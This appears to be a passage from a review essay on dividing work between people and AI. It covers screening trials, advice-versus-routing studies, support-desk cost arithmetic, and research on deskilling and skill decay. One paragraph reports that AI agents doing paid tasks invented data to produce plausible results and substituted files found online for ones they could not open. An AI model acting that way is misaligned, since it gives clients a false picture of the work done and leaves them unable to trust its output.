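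Skipping the tagged scans would remove 56.7% of the readings but save only about 43% of the reading time, because radiologists already read them faster, in 39 seconds on average instead of 67. The remaining scans would be harder on average. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need.

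A Spanish trial has since tested the idea that PRAIM only simulated. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), AI classified low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. All 31,301 women also had ordinary double reading, so researchers could compare the two systems on the same women. The AI system cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it called back 14.8% more women, so it failed one of the trial's three main tests. The increase appeared in ordinary mammography but not in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

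Few studies report what happens when AI reads breast screens alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives the figures from one that did, ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 screens.

| Who reads | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women called back |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| AI and one radiologist | 4.70 | 2.80% |
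| AI and two radiologists | 4.84 | 3.1% |

AI alone did nearly as well as two radiologists at finding cancer and called back about half as many women. AI plus one radiologist found about 15 more cancers than AI alone across the whole study and called back about 700 more women. Whether that is worth it depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against dozens of false alarms and the radiologist's time. Most people would probably say it is, but a health service short of radiologists might get more from them elsewhere.

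Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens. Using AI to sort scans left the number of cancers found roughly unchanged, reduced callbacks by 11% and cut initial readings by 44–70%. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI also maintained detection, but another person had to review disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist, which could offset much of the reduction in work. Eleven of the 13 studies were retrospective, and most of those simulated the AI's effect on old scans.

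Results from old scans may not carry over to a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold. A hospital that skipped this step could send far too many or far too few scans to its radiologists.

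### Is it better to divide the cases or to share them?

The screening systems mix routing with advice, and economists have tested whether such advice helps. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without background information about the patient. The background information made them more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

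Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and treated it as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts with no view either way, sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 80%. The AI's estimate is also 80%. If the two opinions were independent, together they would justify 94%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 80%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

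Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar result in fact-checking. Participants again gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and put in less effort when the predictions were confident. The best policy automated the cases with confident predictions and sent the rest to people along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. This supports the simple confidence threshold that much routing research tries to improve on, at least when the AI's confidence is informative.

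In a 2025 editorial, the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, argued that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

How the AI gives its advice probably matters, though. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after a radiologist had judged the scan alone, so the AI couldn't reduce the effort that went into the first reading. Radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts they saw and still found many cancers that way. Experience may help as well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The average radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, and patient deaths didn't change.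 The drop in rejections shows growing trust but not necessarily growing accuracy, and other changes at the hospitals could have affected the volume.

The authors of *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) went back to the radiology data, using assessments of 324 chest X-rays by 159 radiologists. Their system chose among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. They scored each choice as

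1 − |ρ − y| − c

where ρ is the reported probability of disease, y is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not, and c is the cost of involving a person, which is zero when the AI works alone. A report of 80% on a patient who has the disease scores 0.8 before costs.

When human time was treated as free, choosing case by case scored 0.025 higher than the best single arrangement, meaning the reported probabilities were closer to the truth by an average of 2.5 percentage points. As the value placed on human time rose, the system used people less, until it gave every case to the AI. The gain from routing was small, and it could vanish if a radiologist's time were valued at more than a few points of accuracy.

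*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an older and much-cited meta-analysis, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to hurt performance when the AI was the stronger partner and help when the person was. In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the meta-analysis hardly tests routing. It is mainly evidence about advice, and it fits what Agarwal and colleagues found.

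### People and agents on paid work

Outside medicine and customer service, direct comparisons are scarcer. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired three people on Upwork for each of 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records, designing a logo and building a company web page. They gave the same tasks to four AI agents. The agents worked at least 88% faster and cost 90–96% less, but their work was of lower quality. Some invented data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't open a file they had been given, so they used a different one they found online.

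The people could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their activities involved AI. Those who used it to help with parts of their usual process worked 24.3% more efficiently, while those who had it automate the work took 17.7% longer, mostly because they had to check and repair the results. People chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Wang, Shao and colleagues propose dividing a job into steps and giving an agent only the steps it can easily do by writing a program. This would mean routing smaller pieces of work than a marketplace normally does.

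With prices so far apart, trying the agent first can be cheaper even if it often fails. Suppose a person charges $100 for a job, an agent charges $10 and checking the result costs $20. Trying the agent first costs $30, plus $100 whenever the work fails the check. This is cheaper than hiring the person straight away if the agent's work passes more than 30% of the time. But this calculation only holds if the check catches bad work, and a quick check tends to miss invented data.

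The agents in this study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now several generations old. The gap in quality has probably narrowed a good deal since then, which strengthens the case for trying the agent first. The study compared people and agents working separately, so it doesn't show how well a marketplace would do if it routed steps between them.

### When one worker should do everything

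Giving everything to AI makes sense once the router can't pick out any group of tasks on which a person is worth the cost. This can happen before the AI is as accurate as people. At the support desk, human time on a fraud complaint costs as much as 7.5 points of accuracy, so the AI would become cheaper once it got more than 72.5% of them right, compared with 80% for people. For the complicated billing disputes, it would become cheaper above 82%, compared with 87% for people. An AI above both levels should take every ticket if cost is the only concern. But until it matched people's accuracy on fraud complaints, fraud victims would get worse answers than the desk could have given them, and a manager might reasonably refuse to accept that.

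An all-human system can win for almost the opposite reason, when each side is better at some tasks but the router can't tell which. Take the 300 billing disputes, which cost $2,025 a day with perfect sorting, $3,600 with people alone and $4,500 with the AI alone. Every simple dispute that goes to a person by mistake wastes $7, and every complicated one that goes to the AI wastes $33. If the router sorts a share e of each kind wrongly, the daily cost is

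$2,025 + $4,050 × e

Routing costs less than using only people as long as the router misroutes fewer than 39% of the disputes. A router that assigned disputes by coin toss would cost $4,050, which is more than using only people but less than using only the AI.

So routing doesn't have to be very accurate to save money here. It has to be much more accurate when the AI and a person are closer in cost. If better software raised the AI's accuracy on complicated disputes from 49% to 80%, a complicated dispute would cost $20 with the AI and $18 with a person. Perfect routing would then save only $150 a day compared with giving all 300 disputes to the AI. If the router wrongly sent 10% of the simple disputes to people, it would waste about $158, more than the entire saving.

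## Are people left with only the hardest cases?

The worry that automation leaves people with the worst work is older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial control rooms, where machines ran the plant in normal conditions and operators took over when something went wrong. Designers who thought operators were unreliable tried to eliminate them, but still left them the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate. An operator could end up with an arbitrary set of tasks and little support for any of them.

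Bainbridge also argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Operators who ran a plant by hand built up a picture of what it was doing, and might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no such picture and little time to form one. Something similar could happen at a support desk. A worker who answers order-status questions all morning knows that one courier is running late. If the AI answers those questions, the worker may first learn of the delay from an angry customer demanding a refund.

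### Hard for whom?

A case can be hard for the AI, hard for people, slow, or distressing. A confidence threshold sends people only the cases that are hard for the AI. A router that compares expected costs also counts human time and human mistakes, so it sends people fewer cases that are slow or that they often get wrong.

At the support desk, fraud complaints are the slowest type of ticket and the type that both the AI and people most often get wrong. The AI does even worse on the 75 complicated billing disputes, but these are fairly ordinary work for people, who get 87% of them right in ten minutes each.

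*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects more extreme examples. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts and took a median of 2.2 minutes, while leading models scored below 5% when the test came out in 2025. Such gaps have been shrinking from one test to the next, as Margondai and colleagues note, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models. The gap persists in physical work, where robots complete only 12% of real household tasks. The errands that AI agents hire people to run may also be very easy.

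Some cases that take a long time are simple. In The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like* (2026), a South Korean bank worker describes older customers who need up to an hour of help to download an app and find the right button, which takes more patience than expertise. Easy requests also reach people because customers look for ways around the AI. Calls about lost cards connect quickly, so some customers choose that option and then ask about something else. One worker has noticed a sharp rise in lost-card calls since the AI arrived.

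Distress is the least predictable of the four, partly because the AI can cause it. Wang and colleagues found on Taobao that a failed AI attempt can leave a human worker with an angry customer as well as an unsolved problem. A worker at South Korea's tax service told The Korea Times that she often can't tell from the AI's conversation history what the caller wanted, so she has to ask them to start again, which makes them angrier.

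Automation might make content moderation less distressing. If a model removes the posts that plainly break the rules, as in the example from Nalisnick and colleagues, people get the ambiguous ones, which may be harder to judge but less disturbing than the most graphic images. The benefit would shrink if people had to confirm every removal or label graphic images to train the model. This is only inferred from how such a filter works, and confirming it would require counts of what moderators see before and after the filter is introduced.

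### Fewer tickets, more time on each

Suppose the support desk gives all its order-status tickets to the AI. People keep 40% of the tickets but 71% of the hours. The last column shows what happens if the router also sends the simple billing disputes to the AI.

| | People do everything | AI takes order status | AI also takes simple disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets for people | 1,000 | 400 | 175 |
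| Human hours | 140 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Average time per ticket | 8.4 minutes | 15 minutes | 21.4 minutes |
| Fraud complaints, as a share of people's tickets | 10% | 25% | 57% |
| People's error rate | 5.9% | 10.3% | 17% |
| Hourly pay at a fixed fee per ticket | $30.00 | $16.80 | $11.76 |

(These figures assume that complicated disputes take the same ten minutes as simple ones. In practice they would probably take longer.)

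The pay row assumes a fee of $4.20 per ticket, or $30 an hour with the original mix. Once order-status tickets are gone, a worker finishes four tickets an hour instead of about seven, and hourly pay falls by 44%. The desk then gets 100 hours of work for $1,680 instead of $3,000, though nobody decided to cut wages. This is a realistic risk, since Alibaba paid its remote Taobao workers by the chat.

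The error rate nearly triples from the first column to the last, even though everyone handles each kind of ticket as well as before. A manager comparing this year's figures with last year's would conclude that the staff had become careless as well as slow. The bank worker in The Korea Times complains that the company makes a similar mistake. It sees that each person handles fewer calls, ignores that the calls have become longer, and decides that it needs fewer people.

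The desk still gets 100 fraud complaints a day, but it needs fewer people, so each person handles more of them. Someone working an eight-hour shift would go from about six fraud complaints to eight, and then to almost 13. If the desk kept all its staff, each would still get about six and have time to spare. The staffing decision therefore concentrates distressing work as much as the router does.

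### When automating most cases saves little work

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, sets out the accounting for a different kind of work, the security, legal and technical reviews that companies carry out before they approve a software project. If the old system needed no separate upkeep, the human work that remains after automation, as a share of the original, is

φη + (1 − φ)μ + r + b

Here φ is the share of the original hours that went into the cases people keep, and η is the time those cases take now divided by the time they took before. μ is the share of the original time that people still spend reviewing the other cases. r is the time spent correcting errors and b is the time spent maintaining the system, both as shares of the original hours.

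For the support desk with order-status tickets automated, φ is 0.71, so 71% of the work remains if nothing else changes. But if the remaining tickets each take 40% longer, perhaps because customers arrive angry and have to repeat themselves, people are back to 140 hours. If people also spend a minute checking each of the AI's 600 tickets, a 30% increase in time per remaining ticket is enough to eliminate the saving.

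Canale's example starts with 140 full-time reviewers. After automation, people keep about 23% of the cases, which account for 47% of the original hours. Under four sets of assumptions, the remaining work requires 44, 85, 89 or 169 reviewers. In the lowest estimate, each case people keep takes them half as long as before. In the highest, each takes 50% longer, and there is also a lot of checking, rework and upkeep. The AI takes the same share of cases in all four, so it's impossible to tell from that share alone whether the company needs fewer people or more.

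Upkeep matters most for rare tasks. In another of Canale's examples, automating a type of review that happens five times a month raises human work from 120 hours to 174, largely because it adds 66 hours of maintenance. These numbers are all invented, so they show that automation can add work, but not that it often does.

*AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, from the trade publisher ICMI, gives the example of a call centre that receives 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, and AI takes 60% of them. If those are the three-minute routine calls that the article describes, the other 40,000 average 10.5 minutes and account for 70% of the original call time.

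### What workers report

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 168 South Korean call-centre workers by the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions between September and November 2025. According to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, 63.1% had received complaints related to AI systems. Average daily complaints rose from 8.55 before AI to 10.08 afterwards, and 60.8% of workers said their conditions had got worse. The Korea Times adds that there were fewer calls per day but they were longer on average, as expected from the support-desk arithmetic.

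The survey is weak evidence that people get the hardest cases. A union body ran it, the sample was small, and some respondents worked at centres that had no AI. Complaints about an AI system also reflect how annoying customers find it, which may have little to do with how hard the remaining problems are. A bad system could produce most of these results even if it took few easy calls away from people.

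Individual accounts need some caution too. The bank worker went from about 200 calls a day to between 120 and 130, and said that each lasted two to three times as long. Those figures would mean 20% to 95% more time on the phone every day. An increase is believable, but the figures are probably imprecise.

In a statement published by Chuck Schumer's US Senate office, Salaam describes a much larger US survey, with responses from nearly 3,000 call-centre members of the Communications Workers of America, collected with Cornell and McMaster universities, and argues that AI tools increase stress. But Salaam also blames surveillance and loss of discretion, which can make a job more stressful even if the cases stay the same. A researcher interviewed by McMaster's DeGroote School of Business says more specifically that AI handles the simple calls and that complicated ones that anger customers now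 make up most of the workers' load. The researcher also reports more stress leave, but gives no figures.

The trade press makes the same claim with weaker evidence. UC Today's *AI in Contact Centers* cites a Calabrio survey in which 61% of contact-centre leaders said customer conversations had become more challenging since they adopted AI. These are managers' impressions, and Calabrio sells software for managing call-centre staff to such managers. *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout* (Pasto, 2026), an opinion column by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes human staff as stuck in a permanent escalation role. Such articles may be repeating one another, so their agreement is weak evidence.

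The Taobao experiment can't settle the question because it barely changed workers' mix of cases. Only 5.8% of chats were eligible for the AI, and workers still handled all the others.

In office work, people may be left with checking AI output rather than with hard cases. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, had a language model redesign 10,000 roles in the UK Civil Service. The model replaced tasks it classified as doable by AI with new ones, filling any time this freed. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved checking AI output. The share of working time spent on checking and assurance of all kinds rose from 8.7% to 14.5%.

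The model filled the freed time mostly with routine reporting and monitoring, such as keeping trackers and writing regular summaries. This added work was easier to automate than the tasks the roles had kept, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that AI could do the whole task. When the researchers told the model to add only work that AI couldn't already do well, the share of added tasks involving direct contact with people rose from about 23% to 44%.

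A language model made these proposals, and no department has adopted them. Still, they suggest that a badly planned redesign could leave people with dull supervision instead of difficult cases. Bainbridge thought this kind of monitoring job was one of the worst, calling it "very boring but very responsible".

### Harder work can be better work

Losing the easy tasks can also raise a job's pay. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) tracked tasks, pay and employment in 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. When automation removed the tasks that required less expertise, wages tended to rise and employment to fall, because fewer people were qualified for the remaining work. When it removed the tasks that required more expertise, wages tended to fall and employment to rise.

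Accounting clerks, for example, lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their typical pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. The least expert clerks were the most likely to go, so the higher average wage didn't mean a raise for everyone. Inventory clerks lost much of their record-keeping and pricing work and kept counting and stocking shelves. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, but their number nearly tripled.

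Support workers could follow either path. If the AI answers questions about parcels and people investigate fraud, the job starts to resemble the accounting clerk's. But an AI can also work out what went wrong and calculate the refund, leaving a person to calm the customer down. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) use this sort of change as an example of how wages fall, with software taking over the specialized calculations and leaving workers with generic customer service. Even when work is very draining, employers have less reason to pay more for it if it needs little training.

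Difficult work can also be more satisfying. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, cite research by Waardenburg on an organization that automated its simple customer-service tasks. Employees found more meaning in work that involved more emotional support, but they missed the "take-a-breather" tasks and felt the "psychological heaviness" of what was left. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study from 1979 in which complex industrial processes were associated with low stress and good health, as were processes that were easy to control. Stress was higher when processes moved fast and operators often couldn't act on them directly. If that holds for support desks, a difficult fraud complaint should be less stressful for a worker who can refund the money than for one who can only apologize.

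The remaining work will also shrink as AI improves, and it won't necessarily get harder for people. Suppose the desk already gives simple disputes to the AI, and a new model raises the AI's accuracy on fraud complaints above 72.5%, the level at which it becomes cheaper than a person. People would then keep only the 75 complicated disputes. Their average time per ticket would fall from 21.4 minutes to 10, and their total work from 62.5 hours to 12.5. If the model instead improved first on complicated disputes, people would handle only fraud complaints, and their total work would fall to 50 hours.

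### What employers can do

Pay is the easiest problem to fix. The desk could pay by the hour, or set separate fees of $2, $5 and $15 for the three types of ticket, which would restore the average of $30 an hour. Separate fees still reward workers who avoid the longest cases within each type, so hourly pay is safer. Targets also have to change, because once the AI takes the order-status tickets, 32 tickets in an eight-hour shift are as much work as 57 were before.

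Paid breaks cost little compared with the value of the work. Five minutes of rest after every fraud complaint would cost the desk $2.50 per complaint, or $250 a day. A person saves the desk $25 per complaint compared with the AI, so the desk could pay for up to 50 minutes of rest per complaint before the AI became cheaper. ICMI also recommends giving staff more unscheduled time and judging them by whether they solve problems instead of by speed. It offers no data on whether either change keeps people in their jobs.

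Another remedy is a mixed queue, in which people keep some easy tickets. Besides Waardenburg's findings, Fortune (2026) reports experts' warnings that removing monotonous tasks could drain workers' mental bandwidth. But easy tickets cost slightly more than breaks as a way to rest workers. Giving a person a four-minute order-status ticket costs the desk $2.20 more than giving it to the AI, while a four-minute break costs $2. The extra 20 cents is worth paying if routine tickets do something a break can't, such as showing workers which courier is late today or keeping them in practice.

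A desk can also limit how many distressing cases a worker gets in a row. When 57% of people's tickets are fraud complaints and they arrive in random order, any three consecutive tickets have a 19% chance of all being fraud complaints, compared with 0.1% under the original mix. A rule against giving anyone two fraud complaints in a row would require roughly as many other tickets as complaints, but the desk has only 75 other tickets for its 100 complaints. Moving 25 order-status tickets back to people would make up the difference and cost $55 a day.

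Such a limit spaces out the distress without reducing it, and works only if the router can predict which tickets will be distressing. A fraud label won't identify a billing question that turns abusive halfway through. The fatigue-aware router described earlier wouldn't help as it stands, because it treats every task as equally tiring.

Employers could avoid some of the distress, because it comes from how they use the AI. If the tax-service worker had a readable summary of what the customer had already said, she wouldn't have to ask again. Staff can often point out such problems before a system goes live, but only 1.5% of respondents in the Korean survey reported any consultation between management and workers about introducing AI. At one bank, according to a worker with 20 years' experience, the AI used Mondays to send customers notices about minor matters such as dormant accounts. Mondays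 were already so busy that the bank didn't let staff take the day off, and the notices prompted even more people to call.

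## Do people lose the skills that the remaining cases need?

Experienced workers can lose a skill through lack of practice (deskilling), and beginners may never acquire it (which some researchers call never-skilling). Suppose the support desk gives all its order-status tickets to the AI. A worker who used to answer dozens a day may get worse at reading couriers' records, while someone hired afterwards never learns to read them. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, also describe mis-skilling, in which someone learns a faulty method that passes for competence. A trainee might copy an AI's mistaken rule about which payments a bank will refund.

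### Endoscopists with and without AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

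The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how many adenomas they found. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (counting those with AI), so a heavier workload may also explain the fall.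 The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

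| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors had a statistically significant gain while using AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after they used AI were almost the same.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss that fades once the AI is gone would show up only in Poland. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five points in this group. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady, but those doctors may have been improving with experience,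 which could hide a loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about lost skill only in the Polish study. One study is weak support for the common claim that AI deskills doctors.

### Programmers and pupils

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can assign AI at random, but most of it covers hours or weeks. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers complete tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them, with or without an AI assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that there were 52 programmers, most of them junior. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster.

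Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the programmers chose their own approach, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that stronger or more motivated learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio at work.

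Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in secondary-school mathematics. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), pupils with unrestricted AI did better in practice sessions but worse than a no-AI group once they had to work alone. A version designed to guide pupils largely removed the harm, so the harm seems to come from letting the AI do the work.

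*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* collects several more results. In trials by Liu and others with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. But in a study of 117 participants by Fan and others, ChatGPT improved essays and had no detectable effect on learning.

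Some AI-assisted training may help doctors build skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better on later quality measures than those who trained without it. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the difference.

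The most useful finding for a task platform may be that work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their solo performance improved overall, but scores from the middle stage overestimated the later performance of people who had used AI and underestimated that of people who hadn't. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game, and those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). A router that estimates people's accuracy from AI-assisted work may therefore send its hardest cases to the wrong people.

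### From assistance to routing

All these studies test AI that helps someone with a task. Routing instead gives whole tasks to AI and leaves people to do the others alone, so its effect on skill should vary by type of task.

People may get more practice at the work they keep. At the support desk, the better router would give each remaining worker about twice as many fraud complaints a day if the desk cut its staff to match. The studies above contain no evidence that these workers would get worse at handling them. The colonoscopy result doesn't directly apply here either. One suggested explanation for it is that doctors move their eyes less when software marks the polyps for them, and a worker with no AI on the screen wouldn't pick up that habit.

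But when work goes entirely to the AI, people stop practicing it, which is more extreme than anything in the experiments. This matters if the work ever returns to people. After the courier's redesign, people could answer order-status tickets for $2.60 each, compared with $4 for the AI. If lack of practice had lowered people's accuracy to 90%, their tickets would also have cost $4 each, and the desk would have gained nothing by switching to them.

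Easy work can also keep people ready for hard work when the skills overlap, as Bainbridge argued about control rooms. Margondai and colleagues cite later research which found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A complicated billing dispute requires similar skills. A desk could test how far simple disputes train people for complicated ones by comparing workers who handle both with workers who handle only the complicated ones.

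### How a small loss can grow

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model what happens when people practise on some tasks and hand the rest to AI. Skill runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. It rises with practice and decays with disuse. If someone always delegates the same share p of tasks, skill settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Dp)

where D is the strength of decay relative to learning. The paper's illustrations use D = 2. The table adds a case where people forget ten times more slowly.

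| Share delegated | Skill if D = 2 | Skill if D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.36 |

When half the work is delegated, workers eventually lose two-thirds of their skill if D = 2 and a sixth if D = 0.2. Nobody has measured D for customer support, so we can't use the formula to predict how much skill workers at a particular support desk would lose.

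With a fixed share, everyone with the same p and D ends up at the same skill, wherever they started. But the starting point can matter if people delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and D is 2. Someone with skill 0.5 who delegates 40% of tasks forgets faster than they learn. Their skill drops below the AI's, so they delegate more, practise less and fall further behind. Someone with the same skill who delegates 25% learns faster than they forget, so they overtake the AI, delegate less and keep improving. At this skill, the dividing line is delegating one-third of tasks. The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

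A better AI lowers the share of tasks that people can start by delegating without their skill falling towards zero. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the limit is 11% even for someone who matches it. For the person with skill 0.5, the limit falls from one-third to 11% or less. More people start out less skilled than the AI, and they must improve more before they have a reason to stop delegating. The AI also improves their results for longer, so the loss of skill takes longer to notice.

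On a task platform, the router makes this choice, and a router that minimizes costs can create the same spiral. Suppose a new employee gets 65% of fraud complaints right and would reach 80% with practice. At 65%, each complaint costs the desk $85, against $80 for the AI, so the router never sends this employee one to practice on. As experienced staff leave, the AI takes over more of the fraud complaints, even though it gets only 60% right. The desk then pays $8,000 a day for work that trained people could do for $5,500.

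Huang and Vishnoi found the same two outcomes when they varied the model, for example by letting people learn from the AI's answers, which raises the lower outcome above zero. But the model assumes that anyone who practises alone long enough becomes perfect, so an unaided learner always overtakes an imperfect AI, and using AI eventually looks worse than not using it. For tasks on which people level off below the AI, as they may on order-status tickets, using AI could give better results in the long run.

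### The augmentation trap

Losing skill can also be a deliberate choice. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who weighs higher output now against lost skill later. Even when they fully understand that loss, they choose a level of AI use that erodes skill. The skill of a worker who uses AI for a share u of the work settles at 1 − u of their full potential.

One of the paper's illustrations sets the rate of learning and forgetting at 0.3 and the discount rate at 0.1, which can be read as 30% and 10% a year. Suppose a tool helps novices and experts equally, and its contribution is 1, equal to the worker's full unaided output, minus a penalty that grows with use. The best plan is to use it for 12.5% of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, then declines as skill fades, drops below its original level after about seven years and settles 1.6% below it. The plan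 is still best because the early gains outweigh the later losses at that discount rate. If the tool contributed more than 1.25, output would stay above its original level permanently.

Caosun and Aral call the long-run decline steady-state loss. It becomes the augmentation trap when the person who decides on AI use is more impatient than the worker who bears the loss. In the same example, a manager who discounts the future at 50% a year, as one on a quarterly bonus might well do, would use the tool for 31% of the work, and output would settle almost 10% lower. At the worker's own discount rate of 10%, the worker would be worse off than if they had never had the tool.

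The paper also finds that workers' skills can diverge permanently when a tool's value depends little on its user's expertise. Experienced workers then reach their full potential, while beginners lose all their skill. Both papers find this split under different assumptions, since Huang and Vishnoi's learners only react to results while Caosun and Aral's decision-maker plans ahead. The split is therefore less likely to be an artifact of one model, though neither paper tests it on real workers.

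### Why an employer would keep people in practice

An employer has a reason to preserve workers' skills if the AI sometimes fails and someone has to take over. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this as a routing decision. In each of two periods, a firm chooses how much work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving the worker lowers output now but builds skill for days when the AI is unavailable.

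In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled. They have the most to learn, so each hour of practice adds more skill. Raising their skill also adds less to the wage bill, because wages climb faster at higher levels of skill. The firm aims only for enough skill to cover a failure, so it gives no practice to workers who would still be above that level after getting rusty. As a result, its best workers slowly get worse.

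Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways AI can improve. If it becomes more capable when it works, the firm's need for a fallback doesn't change. If it fails less often, the fallback is worth less, so the firm cuts back on practice. But people then need more deliberate practice to stay at the same level, because they step in less often. At the learning and forgetting rates in one of the paper's examples, holding skill steady requires 57% involvement when the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% when it fails 5% of the time.

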